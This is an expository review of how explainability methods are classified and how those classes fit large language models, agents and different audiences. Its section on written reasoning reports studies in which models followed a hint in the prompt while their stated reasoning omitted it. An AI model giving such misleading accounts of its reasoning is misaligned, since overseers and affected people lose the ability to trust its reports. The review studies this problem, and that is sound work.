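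Later authors have not settled how to classify methods such as LIME. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) lists LIME under local surrogates, and *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) still treats surrogate and attribution as alternative classes. Zhong discusses LIME as an attribution method in one part of the GFGE paper and lists it with surrogates in another.

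This makes it harder to count how often researchers use each class of method. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) recorded the method used in every study before choosing a taxonomy. It found 17 studies that used SHAP and seven that used Grad-CAM, a heat-map method for image networks. Readers who prefer another taxonomy can regroup these counts, which would be impossible if the review had recorded only classes.

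### Counterfactual explanations

"Local" and "example-based" also overlap. The counterfactual "With one missed payment you would have been approved" is local because it concerns one decision, and example-based because it describes an applicant who differs from the real one in a single respect. Paterakis and colleagues therefore list counterfactuals beside prototypes (typical cases) and influential instances (training cases that strongly affected the model).

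The labels "simplification" and "feature relevance" cause a more substantial problem, because neither fits counterfactuals well. Speith notes that Belle and Papantonis classify counterfactuals as local in their overview but describe them in the section on simplification, although a counterfactual contains no simpler model. Speith himself puts them under feature relevance because they indicate which input values would have to change. That is true, but unlike attributions, counterfactuals don't measure how much each input contributed, so putting both in one class hides a difference that mattered in the loan example.

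### TCAV

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how much a concept chosen by a person matters to one of a model's classes. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The analyst collects some images of stripes and some other images, and records the network's internal values for both sets at one layer. A simple linear classifier that separates the two sets then gives a direction, *v*, that stands for "more striped". For each zebra image, the analyst calculates whether a small step along *v* would raise the network's zebra score. The result is a fraction:

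TCAV score = zebra images whose score would rise along *v* ÷ all zebra images

A score of 0.9 would mean that more stripes push the network towards "zebra" in 90% of the zebra images.

TCAV could have both labels, because "concept model" refers to the terms in which it explains a class and "meta-explanation" refers to how it produces the explanation. The second label fits under Samek and Müller's description of meta-explanations as methods that go beyond individual explanations towards the model's general behaviour. Speith describes them more narrowly, as methods that combine the explanations produced by other methods, which excludes TCAV because it works directly on the network. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from Speith's narrower wording.

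The surveys also disagree about TCAV's scope. Speith classes it as global, as do Paterakis and colleagues, but Karimi's *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) puts it among methods that explain specific decisions. Karimi's classification fits the calculation for a single zebra image but not the final score, which describes all the zebra images. A better label might be "semi-local", which *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) uses for explanations of what a whole class of images has in common.

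### DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients

Both are feature attribution methods for neural networks that measure contributions from a baseline the analyst chooses. They were designed to avoid a weakness of plain gradients. Suppose the lender counted income only up to 30,000, so that income added 2 × min(income, 3) to the score. For the applicant who earns 40,000, a slightly higher income would not change the score. The gradient is therefore zero, which makes income look irrelevant, even though it added 6 points compared with no income.

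Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

contribution of input *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × average of ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ along the path

Here the gradient is 2 for the first three-quarters of the path and 0 for the rest, an average of 1.5. Multiplying by the distance of 4 gives a contribution of 6. DeepLIFT also gives 6, but it compares the network's values for the input with those for the baseline, then passes the differences back through the network in one sweep.

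McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients gradient-based. Samek and Müller put Integrated Gradients under local perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that use the model's structure. For Integrated Gradients, the two surveys differ only in what they call the class. Samek and Müller's class of local perturbations explicitly includes methods that use gradients, since a gradient is the response to a very small change.

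The disagreement over DeepLIFT is substantive. A perturbation method usually alters the input many times and runs the model on each version, whereas *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the paper that introduced DeepLIFT, describes a single backward pass after the prediction. Samek and Müller's label fits this procedure better. McDermid and colleagues may call DeepLIFT perturbation-based because it uses a comparison with a baseline, or because of its link to SHAP, which they also call perturbation-based. *ISeeU* (2019), a study of predicted deaths in intensive care, cites a result by Lundberg and colleagues that DeepLIFT can quickly approximate Shapley values when the baseline is set to the features' expected values. *MIMIC-IF* (2021), another study of intensive-care data, appears to use a third arrangement, with both DeepLIFT and SHAP under gradients.

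### Speith's three remedies

Speith's main proposal is a combined taxonomy. It keeps stage, scope and applicability, adds functioning, result and output format, and allows other dimensions such as the type of input data. A method can have more than one entry in many of these dimensions.

This works well for LIME. Its entry would list it as a post hoc, local, model-agnostic method that works by perturbation, produces a surrogate model and feature relevance, and has a mixed output format. Every sensible label from the table has a place, so nobody has to choose between "surrogate" and "feature importance". "Local" and "visual" are no longer alternatives either, because they belong to different dimensions.

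Using several dimensions works less well for the other methods. Speith puts both counterfactuals and TCAV under feature relevance, then suggests subclasses to separate them by whether the features are the model's inputs or concepts defined by the user. The dispute over Integrated Gradients also remains. The functioning dimension has one entry for perturbations and another for using the model's structure. Speith gives gradients as a popular example of using structure, while Samek and Müller put them under perturbations. More dimensions don't help when two people apply the same label differently. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* partly addresses this by giving classification rules for each of its four dimensions.

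The second remedy is a database of methods that users could search and sort by any dimension. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets are a start, but Speith wants a database that also makes methods easy to compare. It would at least make conflicting entries visible. The third remedy is a decision tree that leads users to a suitable method through a series of questions, like the one in IBM's toolkit. Unlike IBM's tree, Speith's could ask the same question in several places and reach the same method by different routes. He also suggests separate trees for high-stakes uses and for researchers from outside computer science.

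Authors still use different approaches since Speith's review. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) cites him and uses the conceptual approach, while *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) groups methods by underlying mechanism. Innani and colleagues come closer to his combined taxonomy by placing their five families of methods within the dimensions of stage, type and scope.

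### The case for several taxonomies

Perhaps nobody needs a single taxonomy. Speith appeals in a footnote to explanatory pluralism, the view in the philosophy of science that one phenomenon can have several legitimate explanations, depending on what people want to know. He accepts that taxonomies with different aims will differ, but adds that they would fail if people treated them as strict descriptions of what exists.

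In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) asks what a method explains (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder), how (the instrument) and why (the goal). He holds that people ought to adopt an instrument if and only if it furthers their end, which is to explain a given topic to a given stakeholder. That end may in turn serve a further goal, such as trust. On this view, researchers propose different methods largely because they are pursuing different ends.

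Buchholz thinks the stakeholder alone does not determine the method. A loan applicant with no technical background may want to know only why the bank refused, but one interested in machine learning may also ask how the system works internally. The two topics call for different methods, even though the type of stakeholder is the same. Several methods may also suit the same end. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) likewise holds that one input and output can have more than one satisfactory explanation.

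It makes sense to have both result-based and functioning-based taxonomies, since a bank choosing a method and a researcher inventing one have different questions. But that doesn't justify the disagreement over DeepLIFT, because McDermid and colleagues and Samek and Müller were both describing how the method works. Sorting by purpose still requires judgement. Ribeiro and colleagues said that LIME was for "users", which Buchholz had to translate into people who operate a system and people who make decisions with it. He describes his entries for LIME and counterfactuals as debatable.

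*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, argues for defining its terms "once and for all". Researchers would first collect and compare current usages, then judge the proposed definitions by agreed criteria. Shared definitions would still allow different taxonomies, since researchers could agree on what "perturbation" means without having to sort methods by it. But *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) still finds no consensus even on what an explanation is. It asks researchers to specify what they are explaining and to whom, which are also Buchholz's first two questions.

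### GFGE: classifying steps

Zhong's General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE) classifies the steps of a method instead of the method as a whole. Each step has one of five roles:

- Data interpretation establishes what the inputs mean and which of them could change.
- Model interpretation reads parts of the model that it actually uses to make predictions.
- Output interpretation records what the model returns.
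- Post hoc interpretation covers any additional analysis, such as fitting a surrogate or searching for a counterfactual.
- Aggregation selects findings and presents them to a particular audience.

The analyst also states the question, the audience and the context. For every claim, a record lists its source, the step that produced it, the earlier claims it depends on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations. Steps can repeat and occur in different orders, so a method that first computes an attribution and then uses it to search for counterfactuals doesn't have to fit into one class.

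For LIME, the post hoc step alters the input and fits the surrogate, and aggregation presents the surrogate's weights as important features. Assigning the two labels to consecutive stages of one procedure is better than just listing both. For the refused applicant's counterfactual, post hoc interpretation finds the version with one missed payment, and output interpretation confirms that it scores 4. If the applicant asked what to do now, data interpretation should add that nobody can undo a past missed payment. A reader could not tell from a conventional label such as "local, post hoc" that this information was missing.

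GFGE helps less with DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. Zhong assigns the calculation of any attribution to the post hoc role, even when it uses the model's internals. Both methods therefore have the same role, whether DeepLIFT is considered to perturb the input or use the model's structure. An analyst could describe this difference in the record, but the five roles don't capture it.

The framework also doesn't measure quality. A complete record shows where a claim came from, but the claim may still be unfaithful to the model or useless to the applicant. Zhong acknowledges this and how little GFGE has been tested. Zhong alone applied the rules to three deliberately chosen methods and compared the results with two other frameworks, without a user study. The obvious next test, which Zhong proposes, is to have at least two people independently code unfamiliar methods and report how often they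 agree. Until then, nobody knows whether GFGE reduces the disagreements Speith found or replaces disagreements about classifying methods with disagreements about classifying steps.

### Are all explanations causal?

Karimi argues that researchers disagree because they have neglected the standard for judging an explanation, which is the system's causal model. He reduces explanation to six questions: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate it, how the model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a particular decision, and why the decision would have differed with another input.

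Karimi represents the causal model as a structural causal model, written ⟨**U**, **V**, **F**, *P*(**U**)⟩. **V** contains the variables that the model explains, and **U** contains the outside influences on them. **F** is a set of equations that compute each variable in **V** from its causes, and *P*(**U**) is the probability distribution of the outside influences. Such a model can answer questions about what people observe, what would happen if somebody changed a variable, and what would have happened in a past case if a variable had been different. Karimi matches two of his six questions to each type.

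The loan example shows why this could matter. By the lender's formula, the applicant would have been approved with an income of 50,000. But if the better-paid job required a car, and the applicant had to borrow another 10,000 to buy it, the score would be 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 and the lender would still refuse. The counterfactual is correct about the formula but is poor advice, because it leaves out how the applicant's income and debt are connected. Paterakis and colleagues also warn that ordinary counterfactual explanations differ from causal ones.

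Karimi offers two theorems in support. The first is that full access to the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions accurately and completely, under standard assumptions such as no unmeasured common causes. The second is that such access is necessary, because any causal model that differs from the true one in an equation or in *P*(**U**) gives a wrong answer to at least one question.

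Both results are weaker than they sound. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so sufficiency follows almost directly from the definition. For necessity, he assumes that any two different causal models in the class under consideration give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which is very close to what he wants to prove. Karimi denies that the argument is circular and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier in statistics, an ideal that researchers rarely have but can try to approximate. That is a reasonable defence of causal models as a goal, but the theorems don't show that people need a causal model for every explanation.

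It also matters which system the causal model describes. Karimi distinguishes the predictive model from the causal model of the world, yet his first theorem is about the process that generates the data. Knowing how income affects debt does not reveal the weights in a lender's formula, so the theorem covers questions about the formula only if the formula is part of the causal model. Someone who can read the formula can already answer those questions. Learning about the world is harder because several causal models may fit the same observations equally well.

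If the programme succeeded, it would give attributions and counterfactuals a common test, since both are claims about what some change would do. It might also help with DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, by drawing attention to which change each method's numbers describe. But it wouldn't settle where methods belong. Karimi lists LIME under both feature attribution and surrogates, and earlier authors, taken together, also put it in both. A causal model also wouldn't determine which variables a person will understand. Karimi accepts that a perfect model of individual pixels would help little, and that there is no single correct way to divide a system into variables.

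Karimi comes close to Buchholz's view when he also concedes that correlation-based explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. He says that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on the stakeholder's objective. An attribution could therefore be enough for a developer looking for odd behaviour in the lender's model, while an applicant deciding whether to take the better-paid job would need to know about the car.

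## Do the categories fit large language models?

The older taxonomies suit models like the lender's formula, which has three inputs and one output. A large language model reads text of almost any length and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the lender gave such a model the application and asked it for a decision letter. The applicant might want to know why the model refused, but also why the letter mentions the missed payments but not the debt, or why it sounds curt. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024), a survey of explanation methods for models that generate text, images or other content, contrasts the single bit returned by a yes-or-no classifier with the thousands or even millions of bits that a generated text or image typically contains.

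Feature attribution still works in principle, but it takes a great deal of computation for the largest models. People also rely on the model's written reasoning, studies of its internal workings, and the sources shown beside an answer.

### Written reasoning

Chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A model can also explain its answer afterwards if asked. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls both self-explanations.

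A large language model can generate reasoning before its answer or reasons after it, and neither is clearly ante hoc or post hoc. Reasoning that comes before the answer is part of the computation, because the model uses its earlier text to generate each new token. But a reader cannot follow how the network got from one sentence to the next, so the model is not understandable by design. Reasons that come after the answer look post hoc, but the network that made the decision generates them, not a separate procedure. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the network has no access to information about how it reached that decision.

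*Position*, the 2026 paper that found no consensus on what an explanation is, classifies chain of thought as post hoc, presumably because its only other class is models whose logic is explicit by design. Chain of thought fits better in Arya and colleagues' "self-explaining" class. GenXAI similarly separates a model's explanations of itself from explanations by another model or algorithm. However, Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model for reasons can affect the accuracy of its answers, whereas running SHAP on the lender's formula never changes a score.

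Several studies have tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects its computation. In a hint test, researchers add a clue to the prompt, then check whether the model follows it and whether the reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two such studies, by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), which both found that models frequently used the hint without mentioning it. For example, a model might refuse a loan because of a note in the file that a senior officer expects a refusal, but cite only the missed payments. A model that mentions the note passes the test, although the rest of its reasoning could still be inaccurate.

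*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes another sign of unfaithful reasoning, which is that a model gives contradictory answers to a pair of questions. For example, a researcher could ask whether applicant A is a greater risk than applicant B and, in a separate conversation, whether B is a greater risk than A. If the model says yes both times, with a different argument each time, the arguments probably don't show what drove the answers. One such pair is weak evidence, though, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. The study found that "thinking" models, which write a long chain of thought before they respond, are generally more faithful than other models but not entirely faithful.

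Other experiments alter the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model probably did not need the missing steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often keep writing long after their answer is settled. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model's stated reasons for an obvious refusal may therefore be less reliable than its working for a difficult calculation, so a taxonomy cannot simply label all chain of thought faithful or unfaithful.

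Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that standard faithfulness tests suit language models. Many of these tests remove words from the input and check whether the answer changes, but a model can react to a missing comma. It can also keep predicting a text's sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses one. They suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. For example, if a self-explanation for refusing a loan cites two missed payments, a loan officer could check the applicant's file. This check helps less if the applicant wants to know why the model refused, and Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

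### Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computation inside a neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires such research to examine internal parts of the model and to support causal claims by intervening on them. For instance, a researcher might switch off one part and see whether a behaviour disappears.

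Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that looks for more meaningful units. It rewrites the model's internal values at one place, *h*, as a combination of a few directions from a long list, *D*. The vector *z* gives the strength of each direction, and training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

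The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the directions in use, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Researchers then read the passages that activate a direction most strongly and label the direction accordingly, for example "starts with S". They call these directions features, although they are not inputs to the model, as a loan applicant's income would be. Researchers use other methods to find circuits, connected parts of the network that together produce a behaviour.

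Most of this work is post hoc because it analyses a trained model. But Barez and colleagues also cover models that developers train to have sparse, more readable internals, an approach closer to ante hoc. Other studies follow features as they form during training, a period the usual two stages leave out.

The distinction between local and global explanations is harder to apply. *From Understanding to Utilization* (2024) classes mechanistic interpretability as global analysis, and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with local explainability. Yet according to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one particular token, which is narrower than explaining a whole refusal letter. A sparse autoencoder has the opposite limitation, because the features it learns from a large body of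 text apply to many inputs but describe only one place in the model. "Local" and "global" refer to how many inputs an explanation covers, not how much of the network it covers.

It is clearer where these methods apply, since they need a model's internals and researchers have to fit each sparse autoencoder to a particular component. Cross-layer transcoders, a related method that links features across all the layers, need especially large amounts of computing. Barez and colleagues report that training a set for Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, took about 3,844 hours of computing on H100 chips. Researchers have published ready-made sparse autoencoders for some Gemma and Llama models, so outsiders can study those models. A bank that reaches a commercial model only through the vendor's interface cannot study it this way, and neither can the bank's customers. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that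 the work is so complex that only people with advanced expertise can do it.

Access to the internals also doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. When researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features recur. A feature labelled "starts with S" may fail to respond to "short" because a more specific feature responds to that word instead. In one test, when researchers replaced an 18-layer model's activations with transcoders' reconstructions, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for only about 50% of the prompts.

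The replacement is in effect a surrogate model, so researchers must ask, as with LIME, how well it imitates the original. They can make it match the original exactly on a single prompt by freezing some of the original computation and adding corrections for the remaining errors, but such a match is weak evidence that the features are right. Barez and colleagues recommend more direct checks, including whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses and whether activating that feature alone brings it back.

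### Sources beside an answer

Many chatbots show web pages or other documents beside their answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a taxonomy by Singh and colleagues that treats retrieval-augmented generation as a way to explain a single output, alongside feature attribution and chain of thought.

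But a citation mainly helps a reader check whether an answer is true, not understand why the model gave it. Suppose the model tells the applicant how long missed payments stay on a credit record and cites a regulator's page. The page may confirm the claim even if the model would have written the same sentence without it. A system could also write the answer first and then look for a supporting page. To show that the source mattered, someone would have to remove or change it and see whether the answer changes, though this test has the same problems as others of its kind.

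Training data attribution instead tries to identify the training examples behind a model's behaviour. It could in principle trace an answer that is not based on the retrieved page, but commercial vendors rarely share their training data. Barez and colleagues also point out that these methods do not account for the model's internal computation.

The older taxonomies record the form of an explanation, such as text or numbers, but the layout of sources can matter even when the content is identical. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people to write a short argumentative essay on a policy question with a chatbot's help. Everyone had access to the same details about each source, but some had to open a list or hover over a citation to see them, while others saw them below the answer or in a sidebar level with the relevant sentence. As the number of citations grew, people with the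 sidebar scored higher than the others on critical thinking, which was measured automatically, and on combining evidence. Everyone had to cite at least four sources, so the result may not apply to people who can ignore the citations. It also doesn't show whether the sources influenced the chatbot's answers.

### Systems that act in many steps

A language model can also work as an agent, choosing its own steps and using tools such as a search engine or a database. Suppose the lender's agent searches for the applicant's credit file, finds two people with the same name, opens the wrong file, calculates the score correctly and sends a refusal. An attribution for the refusal would correctly identify the missed payments in that file, but the applicant needs to know that the agent opened somebody else's file.

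Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, therefore want to explain the whole run, which they call a trajectory:

τ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

Here *s* is the agent's internal state at each step, *a* is its action and *o* is what it observes. A counterfactual for an agent could change an action as well as an input, as in "If the agent had checked the date of birth, it would have opened the right file."

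They tested the idea on 50 airline customer-service tasks. Another language model, GPT-5, read the log of each run without knowing the outcome and marked violations of six rules. It found inconsistent tracking of the situation in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% of runs without it. The sample is small, and the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. It lists 28 successes and 22 failures, but the percentages fit 31 and 19. The results also show only that certain violations are associated with failure, and those violations may not be its cause.

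For comparison, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six marks and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked the rules by their influence on the prediction but could not show where a particular run went wrong, because the regression received only the six marks, not the individual steps. The experiment did not test how well SHAP would explain an agent's choice at one step. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that such an explanation could be informative if the analyst also knew which actions were available and what the agent knew at the time.

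Logs have an advantage over chain of thought because they record what the agent did as well as what it wrote. A log would show which credit file the agent opened, even if its reasoning never mentioned it, but might not show why the agent chose that file. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's stated intentions with its actions, and packaging each explanation with the evidence behind it and the results of reliability checks.

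### What the newer taxonomies change

Taxonomies for language models differ mainly in the property they use first to sort methods. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) starts with how developers adapt a model to a task, either through further training (fine-tuning) or through prompting. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts methods by whether the model has an encoder (which builds a representation of the input), a decoder (which generates text), or both.

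| Taxonomy | Main division | Older dimension it keeps | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainability for Large Language Models* | Fine-tuning or prompting | Scope | How developers adapt the model |
| *From Understanding to Utilization* | Local or global analysis | Scope | Uses of explanations, such as editing the model |
| *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* | Properties of the explanation; properties of what the method needs | Scope, access and form | Parts of an output, whole conversations, the source of the explanation, self-explanation |
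| *Towards Transparent AI* | Encoder, decoder or both | Applicability | Classes for language-model architectures |
| Chaduvula and colleagues | Single predictions or agents | Scope | Execution logs, reliability checks and replay |

None of the five makes stage its main division. *Position* notes that large language models have no known designs that people can understand directly, which suggests a reason. A division by stage would put everything in the post hoc class except a few cases, such as the sparse models that Barez and colleagues discuss.

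GenXAI extends the older dimensions the most. It classifies explanations by whether they cover one attribute of the output, such as tone, or all of them, and by whether they cover one exchange or the whole conversation. It also criticizes the common division between feature attribution and mechanistic interpretability, because feature attribution describes what an explanation looks like, while mechanistic interpretability describes what researchers examine and how. Speith found the same fault in mixed taxonomies. The survey still uses these categories because readers know them.

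Applicability needs the least change to fit large language models, but access needs more levels than yes or no. GenXAI distinguishes black-box access, white-box access to the model and its training, and many levels in between. For agents, applicability should also cover access to the logs. Form fits too, although He and Liu's experiment suggests that it should include how easily people can reach the information.

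Scope needs to be redefined for large language models because "local" no longer identifies what an explanation covers. A circuit for one token and a log of an entire loan application could both count as local, though they have little else in common. A useful description would specify which inputs, which part of the output, which part of the model and how many steps the explanation covers.

The stage category needs the most revision for language models. It would be more informative to ask whether the explanation helped produce the output and whether the same model wrote both. Chain of thought comes from the model and can help produce the output. Reasons given afterwards come from the same model but cannot have influenced the original answer. A retrieved document comes from outside the model and may or may not have influenced the answer, so the applicant cannot tell from a citation alone where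 the answer came from.

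## Who is an explanation for, and when should it be given?

The engineer who built a lender's model and an applicant the lender turned down probably want different explanations. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) found that early papers concentrated on either developers or users, and called for explanations aimed at more specific groups. Other frameworks divide people by expertise, role or the question they ask, so the explanation a person gets can depend on which framework is used.

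### Expertise

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) groups users by three levels of expertise. AI novices use AI products in daily life but know little or nothing about machine learning. Data experts, who include data scientists and specialists in fields such as medicine, use machine learning for analysis, decisions or research without knowing the technical details. AI experts design the models and the explanation methods.

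Mohseni and colleagues' survey divides eight design goals among three groups of users. For novices, an explanation should show how the system works, help them judge how far to trust it, reveal bias and disclose which personal data it uses. Data experts need to inspect models, and to tune or choose between them. AI experts want to understand what a model has learned and to debug it.

This scale combines knowledge of the subject with knowledge of data, but people often have one without the other. A loan officer, for example, knows lending but not machine learning, and so probably counts as a data expert, along with the bank's data scientists. A chart comparing five candidate models would help the data scientists choose one, but would be little use to a loan officer meeting with an applicant.

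Mohseni and colleagues say they separate the groups mainly for "organizational convenience", because the groups' goals overlap. For instance, novices and AI experts may both want to find bias, though they need different tools.

What people already know also affects whether an explanation is worth reading. The survey describes a study in which expert translators preferred a system with explanations only when the explanations contained something they did not readily know. A loan officer likewise doesn't need to be told that missed payments count against an applicant.

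### Role

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and Speith, 2021) divides stakeholders into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In the loan example, the officer is the user, the applicant is the affected party and the lender is the deployer. The officer and the applicant are easy to confuse when people are sorted by expertise. Mohseni and colleagues define novices as people who use AI products, but a refused applicant never uses the lender's model. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), which connects explanation methods to the EU's AI Act, still uses the five classes.

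Langer and colleagues call the interests, goals and demands of these groups "desiderata". In their model, an explanation method provides information, the information gives a person some understanding, and that understanding helps to satisfy a desideratum. Any of these steps can fail. The applicant could misread a correct table of contributions from the lender. Or the applicant could understand the table and want to challenge the decision, but be unable to because the lender has no appeals procedure.

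*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for the construction industry, reports from the same work that a desideratum also has two sides. The substantial side is whether the system has the desired property, such as fairness. The epistemic side is whether the person can tell. Suppose an explanation reveals that the lender counted payments the applicant missed while in hospital. The applicant can now judge the formula's fairness, which satisfies the epistemic side, but the formula is no fairer than before. A developer who tests only whether people understand an explanation would miss this difference.

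Roles are a poor guide to what people know. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) repeats Langer and colleagues' warning that one person can belong to several groups, and that people within a group differ in expertise and expectations. An accountant and a school-leaver may both be refused a loan, but only the accountant is likely to know what a debt ratio is. A loan officer who applies for a loan from their own bank is both a user and an affected party. They may want to know how reliable the scores are when doing their job, but may care only about getting the loan when applying for one.

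### The question asked

A third approach starts with what people want to know. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a question bank of typical questions users might ask about an AI system. They began with questions that existing explanation methods could answer, then added others about the training data, the output and the system's performance. The loan example can illustrate the nine resulting categories.

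| Category | Question about the loan | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Which past loans did the lender use to set the weights? | A description of those loans and any gaps in the records |
| Output | What does a score of 1 mean? | It is two points below the score needed for approval |
| Performance | How often do people with a score of 3 repay? | The repayment rate for that score |
| How | How does the lender score applicants? | The formula |
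| Why | Why did this applicant score 1? | Income contributed 0, missed payments −6 and debt +1, compared with the average applicant's 6 |
| Why not | Why didn't the lender approve the loan? | The applicant had missed two payments, and one would have been acceptable |
| What if | What if the applicant cleared the debt? | The score would be 2, still a refusal |
| How to be that | What would lead to approval? | An income of 50,000, among other changes |
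| How to still be this | What could change without altering the result? | Income could rise to 49,000 and the lender would still refuse |

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM, and collected 170 questions that users had asked or might ask. Of these, 124 fitted the nine categories, 22 were too specific to one product, and the remaining 24 led to five new kinds of question, including how the system changes over time and what its terms mean.

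The practitioners often ranked "why" and "why not" highest. Performance repeatedly came last, especially for users without a background in AI, partly because people could not judge from a figure such as 67% confidence whether they could rely on the output. One practitioner, whose product predicted clothing sales, complained that existing methods addressed "why" but not "why not". LIME might identify the boot cut as the reason a pair of trousers would not sell, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold.

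Only three of the questions were about counterfactuals, which may reflect how few commercial products offered such explanations at the time rather than a lack of interest from users. Liao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people may start to want a type of explanation once they know it exists. The practitioners could also think of uses for counterfactuals, such as letting a supply-chain manager try out different plans.

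The study has other limits. Liao and colleagues interviewed people who design products at one company, not the people who use those products. Most of the products supported analysis or decisions, and users may want more explanation from these than from other products.

People who ask the same question may also need different answers. Some practitioners thought a "how" question needed only a phrase such as "keywords matching", while users with a background in AI sometimes wanted technical details. Their reasons for asking can differ too. A supply-chain manager who asks why a delivery will be late may want to know whether a phone call could speed it up, which depends on whether the cause is a storm or a small mistake. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) describes a framework by Suresh and colleagues that sorts such purposes into three levels: immediate tasks, the objectives they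 serve and broader goals such as trust.

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) later turned the question bank into a design process in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. A team first collects users' questions, then uses them to choose a method, design the interface and evaluate the result. The paper demonstrates the process on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

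### Who, what and how

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) combines role, knowledge and purpose in one framework. A practitioner using it asks who needs the explanation, what it should explain and how to deliver it.

For "who", they rate each role's knowledge of the subject and its technical knowledge separately.

| Role | Examples | Knowledge of the subject | Technical knowledge | Goal |
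|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Researchers, engineers | Low | High | Analyse, debug and improve the model |
| Operators | Doctors, bankers | High | Low | Use its outputs in decisions |
| Validators | Auditors, compliance officers | Medium | Medium | Check fairness, robustness and compliance |
| Subjects | Patients, customers | Low | Low | Understand or contest decisions about them |

Separate ratings remove the problem with the loan officer, who no longer shares a class with the bank's data scientists. But each role still has fixed ratings, so an accountant who applies for a loan is rated as knowing little about finance. Dhar and colleagues allow for people with several roles, such as a developer who audits a model, and say the classes are for guidance. They also warn against relying on job titles, because people with different titles may share a goal. Most of their own examples are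 job titles, though.

For "what", they match methods to roles according to each method's scope, whether it describes the model's behaviour or its internal mechanisms, the models it works on and the resources it needs. They recommend counterfactuals for operators, validators and subjects, and methods such as LIME and SHAP for developers and validators.

Dhar and colleagues' mapping conflicts with Liao and colleagues' question bank. If the refused applicant asks "Why did I score 1?", Liao and colleagues' mapping leads to an attribution, while Dhar and colleagues' leads to a counterfactual because the applicant is a subject. The better choice depends on what the applicant intends to do. An applicant who suspects a mistake in the records needs to know that the missed payments lowered the score, while one who plans to reapply needs to know what would change the result. The lender can't tell which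 applies from the applicant's role or the wording of the question, so it may have to ask or provide both explanations.

"How" covers the format, the language and the fit with a person's work. Dhar and colleagues list a short summary and a confidence score as possible formats for medical predictions. The IBM practitioners' experience suggests that people need some guidance on what to do with a confidence score. Dhar and colleagues illustrate the whole process with an imagined case, which shows how to use the framework but not whether it leads to better explanations.

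### How background changes the reading

People may interpret the same explanation differently. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reported signs of this in an earlier case study, where people familiar with the technical side of computing differed from others in how confident they felt and how well they thought they understood.

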